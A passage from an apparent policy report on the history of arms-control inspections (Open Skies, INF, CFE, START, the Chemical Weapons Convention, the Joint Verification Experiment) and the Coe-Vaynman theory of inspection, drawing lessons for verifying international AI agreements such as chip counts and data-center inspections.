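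Members could also add new sensor types or raise the limits through the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna in which every member has a veto. Such changes did not count as amendments, so members did not have to ratify them. The treaty's review conference in 2010 opened the way to digital cameras.

Members adopted new sensors more slowly than the schedule allowed. Infrared scanners became generally permitted in 2006, but Graef found in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that members were using only still and video cameras as late as 2021. Fiorenza (2021) reported that Germany was certifying an Airbus A319 that autumn, which the German military called the first observation aircraft of its type with an infrared sensor. The schedule let governments use new sensors without renegotiating access, but it did not require them to buy any.

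### What the flights added

Russia made the first flight under the treaty in August 2002. Members had made 500 flights by 2008 and more than 1,500 by 2019, an average of over 80 a year. Almost a third of all flights went over Russia and Belarus.

The flights were most clearly useful to countries without satellites. Davis (2021), in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, points out that most members had little or no access to reconnaissance satellites, and that the flights gave small and medium-sized European states an independent way to collect intelligence. A state without its own aircraft could borrow one or join another member's flight. Canada made more than half its flights over Russia and Belarus.

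The United States had better satellite images but still made 13 flights in 2009, 12 of them over Russia. Aircraft have some technical advantages, since satellites follow fixed orbits and their cameras cannot see through cloud. But an aircraft flying above its minimum height may also have cloud beneath it, and commercial satellites now often match or improve on the treaty's 30-centimeter resolution.

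Governments could also show the images to one another as evidence, which was harder to do with satellite photographs. A government that shows its allies a classified satellite photograph reveals something about its satellite, and the accused state can call the picture a fake. Open Skies pictures came from a sensor that other members had been able to test, and the host held a copy of every frame. Two Hamburg researchers quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) instead emphasized contact between the two sides, saying the treaty was unique in letting representatives of both sit in one aircraft. The value of this contact is difficult to measure. Russian and American crews kept meeting while relations between their governments got worse.

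In a crisis, a member could invite flights beyond its quota. Several states made such flights over Ukraine in 2014. The United States made another on December 6, 2018, less than two weeks after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* classes it as "extraordinary", or outside the routine flights. These flights showed support for Ukraine and gave the visitors a current view of Ukrainian territory, but they required the host's consent, so Ukraine could not use them to send observers over Russian troops on Russian soil.

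### Was it spying?

In 1955 Moscow objected that observation flights would be used to gather intelligence. By 2016 critics in the United States were making the same objection, after Russia asked to put digital sensors on its Tu-154 observation aircraft. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they worried that digital images would let Russia gather more precise intelligence than other members could.

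The treaty's rules partly address the concern about switching from film to digital cameras. The 30-centimeter resolution limit applies to both, other members could inspect and test the new sensor, and it had to be on sale to all of them. Analysts can process and compare digital images more easily, so a digital camera may be more useful than a film camera with the same resolution. But the United States had the same right to switch and could have gained the same advantage.

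A stronger reply is that the host knew exactly what its visitors had seen. American officials learned a Russian flight's route a day ahead, had people on board and received the images. When a satellite passes overhead, a government has none of this and must guess what the other side knows. Russia could collect military intelligence from the flights, but the negotiators had intended every member to do so and had agreed how detailed that intelligence would be.

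Treaty members promised to use images from the flights only for the treaty's purposes, but nobody could check whether they did. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal in May 2020, he said Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision weapons. Russia could probably have bought adequate images of power stations from commercial satellite companies, so leaving the treaty offered limited protection against such targeting.

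### Kaliningrad, Georgia and the year without flights

The most damaging disputes were over particular places. Kaliningrad is a small, heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometers, saying that a Polish flight that year had endangered civil aviation. Other members said the limit broke the treaty and reduced their coverage of an important military area. In February 2020 Russia allowed Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to fly 505 kilometers over the territory. Davis suggests that Russia may have timed this to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

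The other long dispute was over a rule that aircraft must stay at least ten kilometers from the border of any country outside the treaty. Russia recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states after its 2008 war with Georgia, and from 2010 it applied the rule to its borders with them. The United States and other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which belonged to the treaty, so they held that the rule did not apply. Georgia responded in 2012 by banning Russian flights over its territory. In 2018 Russia offered to allow flights within ten kilometers of these borders if Georgia would accept Russian flights again, but the two countries had not resolved the dispute by the end of 2020.

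The dispute over the strip, which was only ten kilometers wide, kept members from agreeing on the quotas for 2018, and none of the 34 made a regular flight that year. Under the treaty's fallback rule, the previous year's distribution continues for a state whose share is in dispute, but the rule did not prevent the stoppage.

In 2017 the United States imposed its own restrictions, limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet is based, and no longer letting Russian crews stay overnight at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that American aircraft could use. After flights resumed in 2019, Russia refused to let a joint American and Canadian flight pass over a large exercise, citing safety and saying the United States had turned down another time slot. This refusal was arguably more serious than the dispute about the border strip, because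 the treaty was meant to show what armies were doing.

### The withdrawals of 2020 and 2021

The United States had raised serious concerns about Russia's conduct in its compliance reports since 2005, but did not formally find a violation in the public versions until 2018. On May 21, 2020, the Trump administration announced that it would leave the treaty because of Russia's breaches, but said it might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Russia denied any breach. Ten NATO countries and two partners said they shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and would stay. A group of retired European commanders and ministers, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned that Russia could still watch American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. The withdrawal took effect on November 22.

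Three months earlier, a Russian aircraft had flown over Germany on a route that included Ramstein, a major American air base, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*. The flight illustrated the commanders' point. Russia wanted to keep making such flights and to stop America's allies from passing on their pictures of Russia, and in November Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov demanded written guarantees of both.

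Russia first proposed new rules through the Consultative Commission. On December 22, 2020, it sent the other members a note demanding that they accept its draft before January 1. Sixteen European states refused, although they were willing to keep discussing the matter in the commission. On January 15, 2021, Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw from the treaty.

Russia's demand made more sense as a call for equal treatment than as a way to protect secrets, because American satellites could already photograph Russia in more detail. If the allies shared their pictures, the United States would get much of the treaty's benefit without accepting any flights over its own territory. The shared images had been one of the treaty's attractions, but they became a source of suspicion once the United States left and its allies stayed.

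Russia said for some months that it might halt its own withdrawal if the United States rejoined the treaty. President Biden had criticized the U.S. withdrawal as a candidate, but rejoining would normally have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In March 2021 the State Department told allies that returning to a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the wrong message, and in May the administration told Russia it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice on June 18 and left on December 18, during the troop build-up that preceded its invasion of Ukraine ten weeks later.

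### The treaty in 2026

The treaty has no end date, and the 32 states that remained after Russia left pledged to continue it. They held their fifth review conference in Vienna in October 2025, with Bosnia and Herzegovina as chair. According to *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna* (Karimkhanov, 2025), the chair led discussions on improving procedures and technical standards for flights.

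The members now have much less to observe. At the conference, a Belarusian diplomat said the two withdrawals had reduced the treaty's area by 80%, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. NATO members do not fly over one another, which leaves few countries of military interest. One is Belarus, but it relied on Russia's observation aircraft and trained staff and has none of its own. It asked Germany and Romania about leasing an aircraft, and both replied that dialogue was impossible in the current political and military circumstances. Belarus says it will stay in the treaty to preserve the wider system of arms control, and admits that it is not staying for any benefit to itself.

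## Inspections under weapons treaties

Under the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty, visitors mostly checked things that neither agreement limited. Inspectors need deeper access when a treaty bans something, because the host may then have a violation to hide. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was the first treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union with intrusive inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, about 2,700 missiles.

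### Missile bases under the INF Treaty

The Soviet and American governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, with the dimensions and weight of each type of missile. The lists named 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, some of them in allied countries. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official American history completed in 1993, describes five kinds of inspection.

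| Inspection | Purpose | Largest team | Time on site | American inspections by August 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first lists, in July and August 1988 | 10 | 24 hours | 114 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site no longer has banned missiles | 10 | 24 hours | 133 |
| Short-notice | Check sites again later, up to 20 times a year at first | 10 | 24 hours | 60 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles | 20 | Until finished | Repeated visits to eight sites |
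| Portal monitoring | Watch the exits of one factory | 30 | Continuous | One site |

For a short-notice inspection, an American team flew to Moscow or, for eastern sites, to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, and named the site only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and on arrival gave it a diagram showing where the missiles and launchers were. The inspectors could post people at the exits and search any vehicle big enough to carry a missile, so the hosts could not drive a missile out while the team was busy elsewhere.

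Size also determined what inspectors could enter. The treaty's inspection protocol, in a copy kept by FAS, let them look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher. They could measure smaller ones only from the outside. A host could therefore keep documents and electronics private by storing them in a small room. Inspectors could look at a missile and measure it, but not open it. They brought tape measures, scales, flashlights and two Polaroid cameras. Only the hosts could take pictures, at the inspectors' request, and each side kept a print.

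Telling a banned missile from a permitted one was harder. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for the SS-20, a banned missile, into bases for the SS-25, which had a longer range and was legal. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister could conceal an SS-20. But the SS-20 had three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 had one, so the two gave off different patterns of neutrons. In 1989 a special American team took reference readings at one base of each kind, and later teams measured closed canisters from the outside. If a reading differed from the reference by no more than 50%, the inspectors accepted the missile as permitted. Otherwise the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened.

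This test gave inspectors the answer they needed without showing them the design of a warhead. The hosts watched the measurement and received the same data.

Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, said in 1988 that inspectors returned with more confidence about compliance "at that particular site", and that the treaty did not let them go anywhere at any time. Finding a missile hidden at an unlisted site would have been left to satellites and spies.

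### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Counting missiles at bases would not have shown whether a factory was building more, so each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals region, where a plant had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987.

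The inspectors patrolled the plants' fences and checked what came out, but could not go inside. The hosts had to declare in advance any load large and heavy enough to be a banned missile, and send it through a single gate. Inspectors could weigh and measure vehicles at the exits, but had to let smaller or lighter ones leave without further inspection.

At Votkinsk, the SS-25 again caused the most difficulty. Its first stage resembled that of the SS-20, and it left the plant in a similar canister and railcar. But its second stage was 3.07 meters long, compared with 2.87 meters for the SS-20. The Americans could X-ray a canister to measure the stages inside, and eight times a year they could have one opened, though the missile stayed in it. At Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, the Soviet inspectors chose to use a tape and a measuring rod instead of installing an X-ray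 machine.

The Americans learned more than whether SS-20s were leaving Votkinsk. Their monthly reports recorded how many large missiles had passed through the gate, so they also had a running count of SS-25 shipments, although the treaty did not limit that missile. They did not see how the plant made its missiles, or what was in loads too small to be a missile. (At a data center, a similar watch could follow chips through the gates, but a model could leave through a network cable.)

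The system took almost two years to work as planned. American inspectors arrived in July 1988, but their X-ray machine was not ready until January 1990. Soviet officials then raised concerns about radiation safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. On March 1 they refused to let the Americans X-ray a railcar. The car sat under guard in the American compound until March 9, when the plant's officials said they were taking it away. The American commander protested and used the right to have the canister opened. Two more railcars left that day without being X-rayed.

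Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks they agreed on changes to the procedure, and the machine was in use by the end of March. The manual checks and the right to open a canister still gave the Americans a way to identify the missile while the host blocked the main instrument.

Resident inspection also burdened the inspectors and the companies they watched. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor. They lived on about 2.5 acres and could leave only with escorts and a day's notice. Hercules had to build a two-mile fence around a working plant and train its employees in security, although it had already stopped making the banned motors. The United States had offered the site largely for reciprocity.

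The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. According to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the treaty. It accused Russia of developing a banned missile. By then, Votkinsk had had no resident inspectors for almost 18 years.

### Data and quotas under the CFE and START treaties

The 1990 CFE Treaty limited tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe. Like the Vienna Document, it joined an exchange of data to a quota of inspections, but it let inspectors see much more. Each state listed its units and the equipment they held. FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* gives the share of the list that others could inspect:

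| Period | Inspections a state had to accept, as a share of its listed units | With 200 listed units |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 40 |
| Each of the next three years, while states reduced their forces | 10% | 20 |
| The following 120 days | 20% | 40 |
| Each later year | 15% | 30 |

The inspection rate was highest just after states declared what they held, and again just after the deadline for reductions. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the quota could be lower in between because states could watch every destruction of equipment, and those visits did not count toward the quota.

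While the CFE Treaty was still under negotiation, Strait and Sicherman, in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, analyzed how large the first inspection quota should be. They found that the answer depended on choices only governments could make: how large a violation had to be to matter militarily, how often inspectors should catch such a violation, how much risk of a false accusation was acceptable, and how much intrusion to accept for a better chance of detection. An ally could also rely partly on other allies' inspections.

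An inspecting state gave 36 hours' notice of its arrival, but its team named the first site only after landing, between one and 16 hours later. The host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site. It had up to six hours to prepare, and normally had to get the team there within nine hours. The team of up to nine people then chose a unit from the site diagram. If the unit had fewer tanks than the state had declared, the host had to say where the others were. If more than 15% of the equipment was missing, the team could go next to the place the host had named, so the host could not explain a shortage just by saying the tanks were away on exercises.

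The host could cover sensitive equipment and close off a few "sensitive points". It could also refuse to open containers less than two meters across in any dimension, or rooms reachable only through doors no more than two meters wide. But if it covered something, it had to say whether a tank or other item limited by the treaty was underneath and, if so, convince the inspectors there were no more than it had declared. The inspectors could look into a hardened aircraft shelter from the entrance, and if the host kept them out, they could ask it to bring the equipment outside.

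States could also ask to inspect an unlisted area of up to 65 square kilometers. In these "challenge inspections," they could look for undeclared equipment, but the host could refuse them entry. The negotiators thus guaranteed access to the listed sites, where a cheating state was least likely to put extra tanks.

START, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles, bombers and missile submarines. FAS's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* describes how inspectors confirmed that the declared numbers and types were present and that no other items limited by the treaty were there. They needed wide access for the second check, although a host could satisfy the first by showing them a single hall.

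New START, the successor to START I, was signed in 2010 and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, though the host could keep them covered. The other eight were at sites such as storage depots and repair plants. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, so inspectors could compare what they saw with specific entries in the other side's declared data. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

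*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems had followed a weaker one. This fits the idea of opening up in stages, although relations were also improving at the time, as they were during the Stockholm inspections.

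### Chemical plants and the challenge inspection nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows a stronger kind of challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any place, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. Inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours of receiving the request.

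The convention's verification annex sets out how managed access would work. The host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can limit the chemical analysis of samples to checking whether listed weapons chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe of a commercial product. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them, or let only some of them into an especially sensitive room. In return, a host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

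The restricted sample test is the most useful precedent for AI because it lets inspectors get the answer to one agreed question while the host keeps the rest of the data. Covering or turning off equipment would be much less useful at a data center, because the computers are what inspectors would be there to check. A chemical plant can turn off its computers and still let inspectors examine its chemicals.

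The procedure is slow for one meant to catch cheating. Inspectors can give as little as 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but the host may take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site. They can watch the exits while they wait. They then have up to 84 hours for the inspection itself.

No state has requested a challenge inspection. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) say this is because the requesting state must accuse another, which discourages requests when a great power protects the suspected violator. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but it does not explain why nobody has challenged a state without such protection.

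There are other likely reasons. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to be innocent, even though it had several days to clean up. The accuser may also have to pay part of the cost if the council decides the request was an abuse. States also have less confrontational options, such as formally asking for an explanation. In Syria, the OPCW investigated chemical attacks through a separate fact-finding mission.

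The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no way to tell because nobody has used the procedure. Inspectors have practiced it in exercises with hosts who had agreed to take part.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out each other's measuring equipment before they had agreed on the rules for using it. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion.

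The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* described the two methods for measuring the strength of a nuclear explosion shortly before the first test. Soviet officials wanted to measure ground vibrations from far away with seismographs. The US government said such estimates could be wrong by as much as 100%. It preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The blast destroys the cable from the bottom up, and scientists calculate the strength of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens.

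The American method brought foreign technicians and sensors very close to a nuclear device. Troy Wade, then in charge of the US Energy Department's weapons programs, later said that such instruments could reveal something about the bomb's design as well as its yield. Wade (2004), *Interview with Troy Ernest Wade II, June 16, 2004*, also describes an earlier solution from the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. The visitors would send two complete sets of equipment, and the host would take them apart and choose which one the visitors could use. The two countries spent a great deal of money preparing this procedure but never used it.

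At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to measure one explosion at each country's test site with both methods. They signed a detailed, 105-page agreement the following May, when Soviet technicians were already working in Nevada. The Americans needed a perfectly straight hole for their cable at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Soviet drillers said they could not make one, and their first attempt failed. The Americans offered to drill it themselves. Wade expected a refusal, but the Soviets agreed, and military transports flew a drilling rig and crew deep into Soviet territory. Wade put the cost at about $12 million.

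The trial had strict security rules. In Nevada, Americans could not enter the fenced Soviet camp without an invitation. Each side could search the other's belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and rock and soil samples from the test site in crates that three Americans had packed. The State Department called it a misunderstanding, but the three did not return.

The explosions took place on August 17 in Nevada and September 14 near Semipalatinsk. The US government, which had proposed CORRTEX, said in a White House statement after the second explosion that the experiment had shown the method was effective and nonintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The trial also improved the prospects of the Soviet method, because the two sides exchanged data and rock samples from past tests, which scientists could use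 to calibrate seismic estimates.

The rules the two countries agreed on in June 1990 used both methods. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet*, they allowed yield measurement for tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after it was signed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the trial with making ratification possible, but also calls it a product of the thaw under Gorbachev.

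The experiment could settle some of the technical arguments because both governments wanted an answer and each had a preferred method to test. But it was a poor test of whether cheating could be detected, because both sides knew when and where the explosions would take place and neither had a reason to disguise their size. Participants often valued the human contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said that meeting American nuclear physicists was the experiment's main result. The weapons laboratories cooperated for more than 20 years, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* (2018) reports that neither government commented on the thirtieth anniversary.

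### The Uppsala count of 99 mechanisms

The treaties above are well known and may not be typical. Andersson Sundén and his coauthors analyzed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and they published only a short summary.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Institutions such as the OPCW supplied the inspectors for 4.9% of bilateral mechanisms and 47.4% of multilateral ones. They suggest that two states can manage their own inspections but a large group needs a coordinator, and that a state under suspicion finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings.

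If each of the 99 mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, the only counts that fit these percentages are 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The tenfold difference therefore depends on three bilateral cases. Slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms also had no institutional inspectors. The CFE and Open Skies treaties each had many members, who inspected one another.

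National technical means, such as satellites, have legal protection mainly in bilateral treaties. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with them are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven that forbid concealment. This is probably mostly because only the two superpowers had such satellites for much of the period. At least one multilateral treaty, the CFE Treaty, also contains both kinds of clause in Article XV, so the database must either omit those clauses or classify them differently.

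Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, uses cameras and seals to monitor nuclear facilities between its inspectors' visits. A permanent organization is better able to maintain such equipment for decades. But institutional inspectors also often monitor material that stays in one place, so the difference may depend as much on what they inspect as on who employs them. The paper uses these findings to argue for a new international AI inspectorate.

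The counts cover only treaties that states agreed to sign, so they cannot show what a reluctant government would accept. They omit the complete test ban that failed in 1963, partly because negotiators disagreed about the number of inspections. The figures would be the same even if demands for institutional inspectors or cameras had ruined a dozen other negotiations. Researchers would have to study the failed talks as well to find out which demands states refuse.

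Counting mechanisms gives an unused rule the same weight as one that states have used hundreds of times. Baker looked at results instead, and found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. Weaker systems did fail, as in Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon despite international inspections that concentrated on the facilities it had declared. Baker could count only violations that were discovered, so the real record may be worse.

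## What the theory of inspection predicts

Studying the treaties that states signed cannot show why they rejected so many others. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could save the money by settling their disputes on the terms that arming would have produced. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. They argue that states keep inspectors out because inspectors would see more than the weapons they came to check. For example, a visit that confirms a base has no banned missiles may also reveal how best to attack the base.

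### The model

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors and state B may arm in secret. In each period, A offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B accepts or refuses, and decides whether to open its territory to monitoring and whether to invest in a new weapon. A can respond with a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms program of its own. The symbols below are theirs, except that *G*, *E* and *W* shorten longer expressions.

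| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *λ* | Chance that one period of investment gives B the weapon |
| *k* | What B pays for that investment |
| *τ* | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet produced the weapon; it rises as B opens up |
| *δ* | Weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one (below 1) |
| *S* | What the two sides together save by having a deal |
| *G* | How much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it |
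| *W(τ)* | What A can expect from attacking or counter-arming, given what monitoring has taught it |
| *E* | What B can expect if it shuts the inspectors out and then arms |

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A takes for granted.

A deal has to deter B from arming in secret. A rewards B for staying unarmed, and stops the reward if it detects an investment or if B turns up with the weapon. A can afford to offer at most *S*, so a deal can hold B only if

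*δ* [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] *S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The condition sets a minimum for *τ*. If an investment succeeds 10% of the time and the expected net gain from one attempt is 30% of the reward, A must catch at least 22% of failed attempts. If the gain rises to 50% of the reward, the minimum doubles to 44%.

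The deal must also leave A with no wish to exploit what it learns. This requires

1 + *δW(τ)* + *E* ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

The disputed issue is worth 1 in each period, so the right side is its total value over time. The left side adds the current period to what each state could get by breaking the deal. If the sum is larger than the total, no division of the issue can satisfy both. Because *W* grows as B opens up, the condition sets a maximum for *τ*. A deal with inspections is possible only if

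*τ*(minimum) ≤ *τ*(maximum)

A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that would deter B does not exceed the most that B can safely allow. If A can reach that minimum with satellites and spies alone, the two sides can make a deal without inspections.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and monitoring would not have to be perfect. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, take the more common view that states resist limits on any weapon that gives a decisive advantage, which is why most of them gave up chemical weapons and the nuclear powers kept nuclear ones. The disagreement comes partly from Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that one period of arming achieves little and A has time to respond. If a single training run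 of a few months could produce a decisive lead in AI, that assumption would fail, and even good monitoring might detect the arming too late for A to respond.

The trade-off between assurance and secrecy is worse for some limits than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Plants that produce the material are large, few and slow. Bomb-making is a small activity that could take place at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see far more to have the same chance of detecting it. Counting AI chips is like monitoring the production of nuclear material, while checking workloads is more like looking for bomb-making. The trade-off also depends on what else is at the site. A commercial data center holds fewer state secrets than one that also serves an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off the central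 political challenge for some AI agreements and advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, there is no deal. So even if the US government were willing to open its sites, there would be no deal if the Chinese government found the same access too dangerous.

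### How well the model fits the record

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods by asking what officials thought they could detect from outside and what they feared inspectors would see.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors anyway, almost always at places connected with Saddam Hussein's safety. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, and the presidential palaces were big enough to hide a laboratory. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. Saddam had good reason to fear inspections, but American officials took his refusals as evidence of weapons.

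Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor the naval treaties. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain opposed such inspections, though what it wanted to hide was weakness. The Admiralty feared that visitors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. (A state with fewer working AI chips than its rivals suppose might have the same reason to refuse a count.)

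A 1964 proposal to freeze missile and bomber numbers failed, partly over inspections. A similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 after satellites had improved. SALT I limited silos and submarines, which satellites could see, instead of the missiles inside them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The INF Treaty provided for narrower inspections. By then, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real military secrets.

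These cases show convincingly that governments knew about the trade-off. A 1951 CIA estimate said that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to conceal but would also expose more American secrets. The evidence that the trade-off decided the outcomes is weaker. Nobody can measure *τ* or *W*, so Coe and Vaynman had to judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials said, often during the talks whose outcome they wanted to explain. There were other causes too. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, so a freeze would have kept it in second place. Soviet views of inspections softened under Gorbachev before the INF Treaty, as they did with the Stockholm inspections, so a change in politics may have produced both the milder view and the treaty.

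Coe and Vaynman also report that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures how large the cases were, not how much of the arming would have stopped if inspections had been safe.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of early 1963 are unusual because both governments specified how many inspections they would accept. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three a year in August 1960, when the American figure was 20. It withdrew the offer in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Nikita Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had suggested between two and four. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, relayed Dean's account and added that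 Washington had earlier insisted on 12 to 20. By February 1963 the American figure was seven.

William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that could be either earthquakes or secret tests, and thought other information might rule out as many as half (State Department, *Memorandum for the File*, 1963). Twelve days later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used a figure of about 60. He believed that six inspections, or eight to ten, would make detection likely enough to prevent a significant test (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*, 1963).

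Some arithmetic shows what was at stake. Suppose there are 60 suspicious events in a year and inspectors choose among them at random.

| Secret tests among the 60 events | Chance of visiting at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. Seven inspections were clearly worth more than three, but the calculation doesn't show whether a 47% chance of exposure is enough to deter a government, or whether 23% is too low. That depends on how much the government would gain from testing and how much it would suffer if caught. Daley concludes that each number of inspections was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

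The rest of the record supports him. American officials disagreed among themselves about the number. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to find out whether Khrushchev would settle at about five, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Macmillan's letter. Khrushchev thought inspections unnecessary and told Kennedy that he offered two or three solely for the sake of agreement. His number was therefore a concession to get a treaty and had little to do with the odds of detection. *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* summarizes a long Soviet message that Robert Kennedy received that April, which accused the United States of wanting more inspections in order to spy.

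The two sides also disagreed about more than the number of inspections. Kennedy had offered precautions against spying on the way to a site, and wanted inspectors to have freedom only within a limited area. He told Macmillan he was also willing to let either side carry unused inspections over to later years. In a joint letter, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan said they could hardly fix a number until most of the procedures were settled, but Khrushchev wanted the number first. The Western order made more sense, since both the value of an inspection and the secrets it exposes depend on where inspectors may go and what they may bring. Seven tightly restricted visits might have revealed less than three loosely restricted ones. In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether.

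### What a few visits can establish

Similar arithmetic applies to data centers. Suppose a state declares 40 sites, one of them is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit three different sites a year at random. The chance that they visit the violating site in a given year is

3/40 = 7.5%

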